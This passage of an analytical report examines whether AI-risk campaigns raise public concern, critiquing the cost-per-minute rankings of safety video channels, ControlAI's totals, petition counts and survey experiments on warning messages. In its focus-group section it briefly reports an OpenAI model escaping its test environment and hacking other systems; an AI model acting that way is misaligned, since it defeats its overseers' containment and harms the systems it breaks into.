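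Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good video channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy about 10 ordinary minutes per dollar. YouTube advertisements at 3 cents for a view of about 15 seconds would buy about 8, as would a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that cost $8 million and reached 120 million people. Organic video appears much cheaper than these options, and Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses the comparison to advertise a three-month programme for twenty creators. It promises "two hours of attention", or about 120 viewer-minutes, per dollar.

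Articles can also produce a lot of reading time for the money, under generous assumptions. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory calculated 254 minutes per dollar for his group's work in traditional media, assuming that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 on a long one. He conceded that his view numbers came mostly from circulation figures and might be too high.

### How the quality factors were chosen, and how much they matter

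An audience score of 1 represents a random person from the world's population. Most scores should fall between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. To set the scores, Abramovitch watched a lot of the videos and asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they followed. Nearly all of them were people Abramovitch met at a coworking space and a regular social event in San Francisco. Everyone named Robert Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Miles got an audience score of 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers.

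Fidelity values a minute of a video relative to a minute of an average Robert Miles video. A video scores 1/4 if someone would give up four minutes of it for one minute of an average Miles video. Alignment runs from −1 to 1. A donor who most wants to tell viewers to work in AI safety, and values the message "pause AI" half as much, would give a PauseAI video 0.5. Abramovitch called alignment perhaps the most subjective factor and invited readers to enter their own numbers.

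The most cost-effective channels in the adjusted ranking were AI Species, which makes documentaries, and the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Both earn money from their videos. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million.

The table shows how much the comparison depends on the unit, even before considering quality. Michael Dickens, another commenter, calculated views per dollar from the published data. The last column is back-calculated from combined scores he also posted, with the average of the ten channels set at 1.

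| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.1 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2.4 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.7 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.4 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
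| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.1 |

Trazzi's TikTok clips rank first by views and at or near the bottom by minutes. Robert Miles and Rational Animations are about level on minutes, but Miles's adjusted total is about three times as high because his audience score is 12 and Rational Animations' is 4. If Miles also had a score of 4, his total would fall from about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar to about 126.

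Abramovitch and Trazzi disagreed more sharply about the quality of Trazzi's TikTok clips. Abramovitch rated it 0.1, because people scroll past short videos and because clips of other people's podcasts explain little. Trazzi replied that most of his minutes came from clips of one to four minutes and that 61% of his audience was over 35. He rated the quality 2, then halved it to 1 after another reader objected. He also pointed out that the published total of minutes was about a tenth of the true one. With his corrected total and Abramovitch's estimate of the cost, the clips produced about 160 minutes per dollar, or 16 quality-adjusted minutes with Abramovitch's rating and 160 with Trazzi's. A donor would ignore the clips at 16 but count them among the good channels at 160.

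Other creators also found large errors. The 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the whole channel, including popular films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast. Miles replied that he had received about $300,000 in grants, not $1 million, and that the calculation left out the videos he had made for the channel Computerphile. He calculated that his cost-effectiveness was 12.5 to 14.8 times higher than the post claimed. Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about costs, since the $1 million was meant to include the value of his unpaid time.

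With errors of this size, the ranking can't support fine distinctions between channels. Its audience factor also makes it less useful for measuring mass concern. Abramovitch wanted to reach people who might take up technical work on AI safety, and considered a poor computer science student at MIT more valuable to reach than a mid-level property developer in Miami. For a campaign trying to worry voters, the developer's vote counts as much as the student's. Such a campaign would do better to set every audience score at 1, or to give extra weight to people who have never heard the argument. Miles's technically minded viewers would then lose most of their advantage in the ranking.

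### Minutes as a measure of consumption

Several readers objected to the unit. Lucia commented on the post that it measured how much video people watched instead of change in the world, and suggested adding shares, clicks on links and surveys of viewers. Percy, who makes interactive training videos, argued that YouTube's data cannot show whether viewers understood or believed anything, so a more accurate title would have been about the cost per view. Another reader said that counting minutes watched was like counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

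Abramovitch agreed that donors really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He defended minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement, and asked readers when they had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Chen said that he and Abramovitch were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of an adjusted minute, and that having some numbers in public was useful even if they were made up.

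They also disagreed with readers about whether a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. Dickens thought it was worth far less. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the longer video would produce more minutes (240 million compared with 200 million). Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but said he would prefer the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it, so he also values later minutes less, but by a much smaller margin. For mass concern, the commenter's preference seems closer to right, because people can't become worried by an argument they haven't encountered, and an extra hour watched by an existing fan doesn't increase the number who have encountered it.

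Trazzi proposed counting actions per view. His example is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video by Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel. The whole video urged viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood from people at both organisations, produced many fewer emails. That would be fewer than 0.14 emails per 100 views.

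This is good evidence that a direct request gets more people to act, but much weaker evidence that the video persuaded anyone. Viewers who already agreed would be the most likely to send an email, and a video with a small, loyal audience may prompt more emails than one that reaches strangers. Trazzi thought it would be short-sighted to judge every video by how many people act on such requests, because other videos might be the first step in a career change that takes years.

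### What AI in Context knows about its viewers

AI in Context is a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In 2025 it published two long, cinematic videos. The first dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. The second told the story of "MechaHitler", the name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself during a malfunction. The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, while the second had 2.7 million views and about 419,000 hours. Counting staff time, the first video cost about $160,000, or roughly 11 cents per hour watched, and the second cost about $174,000, or roughly 40 cents per hour.

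The videos were popular with viewers. About 4% of views of the first and nearly 6% of the second led to a like, far above the 0.25% that made Trazzi suspicious. The first video brought in about 197,000 subscribers. More people clicked on it over time. The team took this as a sign that the viewers YouTube found for it liked it better than the early viewers, many of whom came from 80,000 Hours' newsletter. This suggests that the video reached well beyond existing supporters.

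The team said it lacked good data on who was watching and whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. It expected viewers to be less engaged than readers of the 80,000 Hours website and less often in its target audience, but also less likely to have found the organisation otherwise. It therefore valued an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. At 11 cents per hour of viewing, the equivalent of one hour of reading would cost between 33 cents and $33.

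The hundredfold range comes from not knowing how an hour of watching affects a viewer, since the team had detailed figures for cost and watch time. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, a team member answered that the team had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact it was having.

### ControlAI's totals and the superintelligence statement

ControlAI published a summary of its results from December 2024 to January 2026. All the figures are its own, and most of the summary concerns its briefings of lawmakers. The public-facing part lists:

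- 18 media publications resulting from its work;
- 14 videos with creators whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total;
- more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers;
- more than 30,000 people who contacted lawmakers through its tools.

Of these figures, the 20 million is the weakest measure of exposure. It counts subscribers to the channels whether or not they watched the video, and counts someone three times if they subscribe to three of the channels. It also leaves out viewers who don't subscribe. Views of each video would have been more informative, and those reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer suggest that the most successful collaborations had fewer than 2 million each. The figure of 18 publications is reported without their readership or an explanation of how ControlAI decided that an article resulted from its work.

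The most useful figure is the 30,000 people who contacted lawmakers, because it counts individuals who took action. They sent a little over five messages each on average. If the Siliconversations viewers did the same, their 2,000 emails came from fewer than 400 people, and the share of views that led someone to act was closer to 0.5% than 2.5%. The 30,000 are also fewer than one in 10,000 residents of the two countries. That may be enough to get a lawmaker's attention in a quiet constituency, but it can't show that the public has become more worried. The total also doesn't separate people the campaign convinced from people who were already worried and only needed the quick way to write that ControlAI's tools provide.

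ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also claims that the organization helps "hundreds of thousands of people" understand the risks, but none of the four totals measures understanding. To support the claim, ControlAI would need to ask viewers what they had learned and, ideally, compare their answers with those of similar people who hadn't watched.

The Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has more signatures. The institute announced more than 15,000 on 22 October 2025, the day the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000, and by June 2026 the institute listed 134,015, so any count cited needs a date.

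This growth shows that people kept signing the statement for months after the initial headlines. But the total can only rise, because someone who signs in October and loses interest by Christmas is still counted. It also leaves out people who read the statement and disagree. The rise from 15,000 to 134,015 could therefore have happened whether public concern was rising, steady or falling.

### Campaign and counter-campaign spending

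In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched *Protect What's Human*, an advertising campaign for AI regulation. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute "could spend up to $8 million", beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On the day of the announcement, Combs (2026) reported this maximum as if it were the budget, describing an "$8 million advertising blitz" in *'Protect what's human'*. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, put the spending in that state at $1.2 million, across television, streaming and the internet.

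At the 3 cents per view that Abramovitch and Chen used, $1.2 million would buy roughly 40 million online views of about 15 seconds each, or nearly four for each of North Carolina's 11 million residents. If the advertisements reached only 2 million people, they would each see an average of 20. The actual number of views could be much lower because television and the campaign's 60-second advertisements are priced differently.

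Industry-backed groups have announced much larger sums. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future said it had raised $100 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements, mainly to promote federal regulation of AI in place of state laws, and does not have to disclose its donors. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that a former White House aide launched the Innovation Council in March 2026 with a $100 million plan to promote President Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections. The article also mentions a pledge of more than $100 million from a group backed by the investor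 Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That group appears to be Leading the Future, so adding all three sums would count its money twice.

That leaves about $200 million on the industry's side, or 25 times the most that the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on *Protect What's Human*. The ratio is only a rough guide to what voters saw, because both figures are announced plans and actual spending may differ. The institute is also only one of the groups that favour regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that wealthy donors to AI safety had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, though social video is a recent change of strategy. The money also has different purposes. Super PACs mostly try to elect or defeat particular candidates, and an advertisement that praises a candidate's record on taxes can do that without mentioning AI.

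Ten political committees were running advertisements by June 2026, according to *AI Super PACs* (2026), a library of industry-funded advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project, which compiled the library, campaigns against large technology companies and acknowledges that it can't catalogue all the digital advertisements. If advertisements for and against regulation run in the same state in the same months, public concern could stay level even though both sets worked, and a researcher couldn't detect their effects without records of who saw which advertisements.

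## What happens when people are shown warnings about AI

The third premise of the claim is that a campaign's message changes what people think once it reaches them. Survey experiments can test this, but researchers have run few of them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which 12.4% used survey experiments. Hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In experiments on warnings, a single article or set of headlines usually raises the average answer a little within minutes. Some researchers report much larger figures, but much of the difference comes from how they counted.

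### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the article's opening lines. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

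In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale than the control group did. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25 points. An average rise of 0.28 points would result if 28 people in 100 moved up one point and the rest did not change.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions before collecting their data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both results remained significant. In the third experiment, they also asked about capability on a scale from 1 to 10, and the result was weaker. The difference was 0.31 points, whereas a shift of the same relative size would have been about 0.56, and it was not significant after the correction.

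The outcome measured also differs from worry. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and someone can decide that AI is capable of a catastrophe without feeling more anxious about it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the later experiments. Press officers wrote in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the texts had amplified fears, which is a stronger claim than the capability ratings support.

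Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from harms already happening, as critics of the warnings often claim. In the first experiment, existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The strongest evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, where ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of 10. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. People in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones.

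That is good evidence about individual readers but much weaker evidence about newspapers or governments, which have limited space and staff. A reader can worry about two things at once, but an editor who runs a story on extinction may have to drop one on biased hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

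### Whole articles

Five headlines give people little exposure to warnings. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used whole articles. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. The others then read a mock news article of just over 400 words, either hopeful or bleak, about what AI would do to health care, jobs, public safety and education. In the bleak version, students might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The experiment therefore tested warnings about everyday harms, not extinction.

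The bleak article had larger effects than the headlines. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers expected AI's impact on these areas of life to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did. The hopeful article improved expectations by half as much. Support for further AI development fell by 0.67 points among readers of the bleak article, and support for federal regulation rose by 0.21. (The researchers print exactly the same coefficients for support for development as for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

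The study's design probably inflates these numbers, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and the control group had no article to skip. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the hopeful article and 877 who read the bleak one. If the groups started out equal in size, over a third of the people given an article are missing. Those people were presumably the least interested or the most impatient, and similar people stayed in the control group, so the groups differ in more than what they read.

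Longer warnings seem to have more effect, though the comparison is loose. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) told some people in a single sentence that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read neither this sentence nor a positive one. The bleak article may have worked because it was longer or because it described harms people could picture. The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

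Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three full articles in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk most. Of its readers, 9% gave the top rating of 7 ("extremely high"), compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

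Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which limited its effect. The result still counts against the idea, raised by Trippenbach and colleagues, that people notice extinction warnings and then dismiss them, since some readers did not, at least in the minutes after reading. Johanna advised caution in interpreting her dissertation because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so something else about the frightening article could explain its larger effect, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out.

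### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

For the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The data are from December 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video, then answered the same questions again. The material included a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning, an Elon Musk video, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. There was no control group.

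Georgiadis's best-known result is that awareness rose among 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. She asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted their awareness as higher if they added AI to the list or moved it up. Someone who had just read an article about AI causing extinction could list AI without being persuaded, so these figures don't show how many people came to think extinction more likely. She also asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century, and the average answer rose 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

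In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose after every item, by 1.5 points for *The Economist* and CNN and by 0.7 and 0.9 for two items from Fox News. Awareness rose among 52% of participants for *The Economist* and around 30% for Fox. Participants also trusted Fox less, so the Observatory suggested that warnings from reputable outlets work better.

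With 50 people per item, the 22-point gap between 52% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the real gap could be large or almost nothing. The items also differed in author, argument and length. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, while another article in the same magazine raised it by about 4. The Fox video did roughly as well as *The Economist* on this measure. Trust in the outlet may well matter, but researchers would have to present the same article under different outlets' names to show that it does.

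The Observatory wrote that its follow-up examined only short-term effects, and it recommended studies that track people over time.

### Why before-and-after comparisons exaggerate

Suppose $m$ is the real effect of a message on the average answer. Let $q$ be any change that comes from answering the same question twice, for instance because the first round got people thinking. Let $d$ be the demand effect, which occurs when people answer as they think the researcher wants. The average change is then:

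- $m + q + d$ in a group that reads a warning;
- $q$ in a control group that reads nothing;
- $q + d$ in a control group that reads something irrelevant which the researcher presents as a warning.

A before-and-after study without a control group measures $m + q + d$ but reports it as $m$. Subtracting the change in a control group that reads nothing leaves $m + d$. Only a control group that reads the irrelevant text also removes $d$. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so the differences they found can still include a demand effect ($d$).

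Counting the people whose answers moved up creates another problem, because many people give different answers when asked twice, even if nothing has changed their mind. These random changes mostly cancel out in an average, but a count of people who moved up includes the random increases without subtracting the decreases.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a deliberately casual poll of about 570 Americans. The pollsters asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, showed each person an argument, and asked again. In the main round, 20% gave a higher probability afterwards and 15% gave a lower one, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the increases would give the misleading impression that one argument had made a fifth of the public more worried.

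In a pilot that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. This result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would have become more or less concerned after reading something unrelated.

The format of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts found that people's answers moved more in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People gave lower initial probabilities when they chose from buttons, two of which offered ranges below 5%. An opinion that depends this much on the answer format is probably not very settled, so a small shift after reading an article doesn't mean much.

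### A lecture audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

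Over the hour, the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint, so any rise in the median had to be at least 20 points. If the middle person in the ranking is near the edge of a range, a few people moving up can move the median into the next one. Of the 89 people in the analysis, 54 gave the same answer before and after, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

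The audience was also self-selected. Most people who attend an evening talk on why superintelligence would kill everyone are already interested in the subject, and many are already worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. That left little room for agreement to rise, and it reached 96% after the talk.

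The sample also shrank during the evening. Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people who answered both surveys, while another 40 answered only the first. If the talk did not change those 40 people's views, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. They may have left for unrelated reasons, but people gripped by a talk are more likely to stay and fill in a survey about it.

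The most useful finding for campaigners is that newcomers raised their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who said they had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up.

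These groups are very small, and the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people shaken by the talk might have underestimated how much they knew before. But the pattern makes sense, and it would matter if it held, because a campaign for mass concern is mostly trying to reach people who resemble the 15.

### The averages side by side

The studies use different scales. Dividing each average change by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison.

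| Study | Outcome | Control group | Average change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | Yes | 0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Same (1–10) | Yes | 0.31 | 3% |
| *Science Communication*, bleak article | Expected harm to areas of daily life (1–7) | Yes | 0.80 | 13% |
| *Science Communication*, bleak article | Support for regulation (1–7) | Yes | 0.21 | 3.5% |
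| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | Probability of extinction (0–100%) | No | 6.8 | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Concern (0–10) | No | 0.7 to 1.5 | 7% to 15% |
| AI Impacts, main round | Probability of catastrophe (0–100%) | Irrelevant argument | 1.3 | 1% |
| Kestin and Soares | Probability of catastrophe (0–100%) | No | 6.4 | 6% |

The measure is crude because a few people who jump from 10% to 90% can account for most of a change in an average probability, which can't happen to the same extent on a scale from 1 to 5. Still, the averages from studies without a control group are not vastly larger than those from randomised experiments. Those studies differed mostly in their headline figures, such as the share of people who moved up or a median that could only change in jumps.

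### Demand effects

People who take surveys for money can usually tell what a study is about. After reading an article on AI wiping out humanity, they may give a higher estimate of that risk out of politeness or because the researchers seem to expect it. At Harvard, the speaker was in the room, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, which anonymous polling reduces but can't remove.

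AI Impacts included an irrelevant text among its eleven arguments. The pollsters introduced it, like the other ten, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. If people respond to the content of arguments, this one should have come last by a wide margin. Instead, it ranked third from last in raising people's probability estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments, and people rated it the third most compelling. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is mostly noise, but the result does suggest that some of the small increases in such studies have little to do with what the text says.

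Hoes and Gilardi's result holds up better, partly because it is so modest. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have given higher ratings, so the real effect is more likely to be smaller than the measured 0.28 points than larger. It could even be close to zero if that wish explains most of the difference. A large hidden effect on the same ratings is unlikely. Johanna's results are harder to attribute to a wish to please alone, because her three articles all warned of catastrophe and still produced different ratings.

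### Paid attention and ordinary attention

Participants in a survey experiment see a warning on a page with nothing else competing for attention, and they have a reason to read it. The *Science Communication* experiment also used its 30-second rule to exclude those who didn't. Researchers call this forced attention. People may pay hardly any attention to the same warning when it appears among unrelated posts in a feed.

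A message's average effect on everyone who comes across it is the share of people who take it in multiplied by the average effect on those people. About 15.5% of viewers watched the whole of Trazzi's most successful TikTok clip. If a clip with that completion rate had the 6.8-point effect that Georgiadis measured, but only on viewers who finished it, the average effect on everyone who started it would be about 1 point.

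The calculation assumes that people who choose to watch respond like people who are paid to, but they may not. In the Harvard figures, nearly half of the audience said they had heard a great deal about the subject or were experts, and their views hardly changed. The warnings that people seek out may therefore mainly reach those with the least room to change. Paid participants are a biased sample too. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study objected that Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, which addresses part of this bias.

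Of these studies, focus groups force participants to pay the most attention to warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The researchers concluded that one story works with both sexes and both ideologies. It starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. This finding is useful to someone drafting a speech, but it doesn't show that anyone became more worried, because people may approve of a message they already agreed with.

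### When people also hear the other side

In most of these experiments, each participant heard only one side. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about either threats or benefits, as did those in the *Science Communication* experiment, whose researchers noted that few studies test the two against each other. Voters are more likely to hear both, especially in an election year in which industry-backed groups plan to spend about $200 million.

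The small first round of the AI Impacts poll suggests that counterarguments may cancel or reverse the effect of a warning. The pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk, and 21 people lowered their probability of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, probabilities rose on average. But the first round had only 40 people, and the pollsters did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so these results are little more than a reason to run a proper experiment. If that experiment found the same pattern, a warning that raises concern when shown alone could have no effect, or even lower concern, in a television debate.

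The Harvard audience also heard objections, and its concern still rose on average. But the speaker had time to answer them, and the audience was already sympathetic. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll proposed adding a reply under each counterargument, which would help show whether people were persuaded by the objections themselves or just by seeing that objections exist.

In the same poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' probability estimates, although campaigners constantly appeal to experts and the 2023 statement on extinction was almost entirely such an appeal. A commenter plausibly suggested that many people found the experts' figure reassuring, because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the average participant had started at 24%.

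### How quickly the effect fades

All the results so far were measured within minutes of people seeing the material. In her first study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Georgiadis cited earlier research to argue that about half of such effects tend to persist. She assumed this was also true of warnings about AI, and experiments on other kinds of persuasion show how much estimates of the lasting effect depend on that assumption.

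In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Effects faded much more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). By a follow-up in September 2026, the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of AI persuaders had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

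If Georgiadis's 6.8-point rise faded like the chatbot's effect in the British experiment, about 2.5 to 3 points would be left after a month, or less than half a point if it faded like the human persuaders' effect. The effect of an article about extinction might last longer than that of an argument about policy because the article is more vivid, or fade faster because reading for three minutes takes less effort than arguing for nine.

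Outside an experiment, though, people may see warnings repeatedly, which could sustain concern even if the effect of each one fades. The Existential Risk Observatory has continued to ask Americans to name three possible causes of extinction, without showing them anything first. About 7% named AI in December 2022, and 34% did in 2026. Repeated exposure to warnings could explain this increase, but public reaction to the technology itself could explain it equally well. The increase also means that many people who see a warning now already link AI to extinction, so results from 2022 may overstate the effect the same article would have today.

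## Isolating the effect of news, advertising and protest outside the laboratory

In the survey experiments on AI warnings, researchers decided which participants saw each warning. Outside those experiments, editors decide what to publish, readers decide what to read, and both react to the same events. If newspapers run twice as many articles about AI in a month when more people become worried about it, the articles may have caused the worry, editors may have been responding to readers' existing interest, or an event may have alarmed both journalists and the public. Researchers have found ways to separate these explanations for other subjects, mostly climate change and elections.

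### Why coverage and concern rise together

Suppose a company releases a powerful new chatbot. Newspapers write about it, but some people become worried without reading a word, because they try it at work or a friend shows it to them. An analyst who plots monthly concern against the number of articles, and draws the best straight line through the points, will find that every 100 articles go with a rise of

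$$a + b \times s$$

percentage points. Here $a$ is the number of points by which 100 articles really raise concern, $b$ is the number of points by which an event big enough to produce 100 articles raises concern directly, and $s$ is the share of the variance in coverage that comes from events. If articles have no effect at all ($a = 0$), $b$ is 2 and $s$ is three quarters, the analyst will still find a rise of 1.5 points per 100 articles. Collecting more months of data would only give a more exact estimate of the wrong number.

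Whether media coverage or public concern rose first is weak evidence of whether coverage caused the concern. Journalists publish within hours of an event and pollsters may take weeks, so coverage would seem to come before concern even if it had no effect. The public also influences coverage, because news outlets compete for readers.

Randomising the news would isolate its effect, but King (2018) said in his lecture *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* that this is usually impossible. He listed some situations that researchers have used instead. A new television tower doesn't reach homes behind a hill, so researchers can compare those homes with similar ones that get the signal. Fox News arrived in some American towns before others. News about AI spreads mainly online and reaches every town on the same day, so comparisons like these are harder to find.

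### Choosing at random when outlets publish

King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White nevertheless managed to randomise some real news. Their 2017 paper, which has the same title as the lecture, describes nearly five years of negotiations with small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for the outlets to publish in. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

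The researchers repeated this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, the outlets published about three extra articles, and the number of Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Over the week, people wrote about 13,000 additional posts, which the researchers reported as 62.7% of a normal day's volume. Compared with a normal week, the increase was 10.4%.

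This is strong evidence that even small outlets can start a public conversation, but much weaker evidence about concern, because people may post about an article to agree with it, argue with it or make fun of it. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 points in the direction of the articles, but the researchers noted that the articles could have prompted people who already agreed to speak up, without persuading anyone. About 3,300 more people than usual joined the discussion on the first day, or roughly one in every 80,000 American adults.

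A campaign could copy part of this design by getting several small outlets to run articles on the same day, but the conditions would be harder to copy. The outlets wrote their articles in advance, avoided breaking news and published in weeks that the researchers expected to be quiet. In September 2026, warnings of extinction were all over the news, so three more articles would presumably have made less difference. A large newspaper, though, may have far more influence than three small outlets. After a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, the researchers saw posts about water quality rise by more than 300% for a day, but they had picked that story themselves, so it is only an illustration.

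### Twelve years of climate polls

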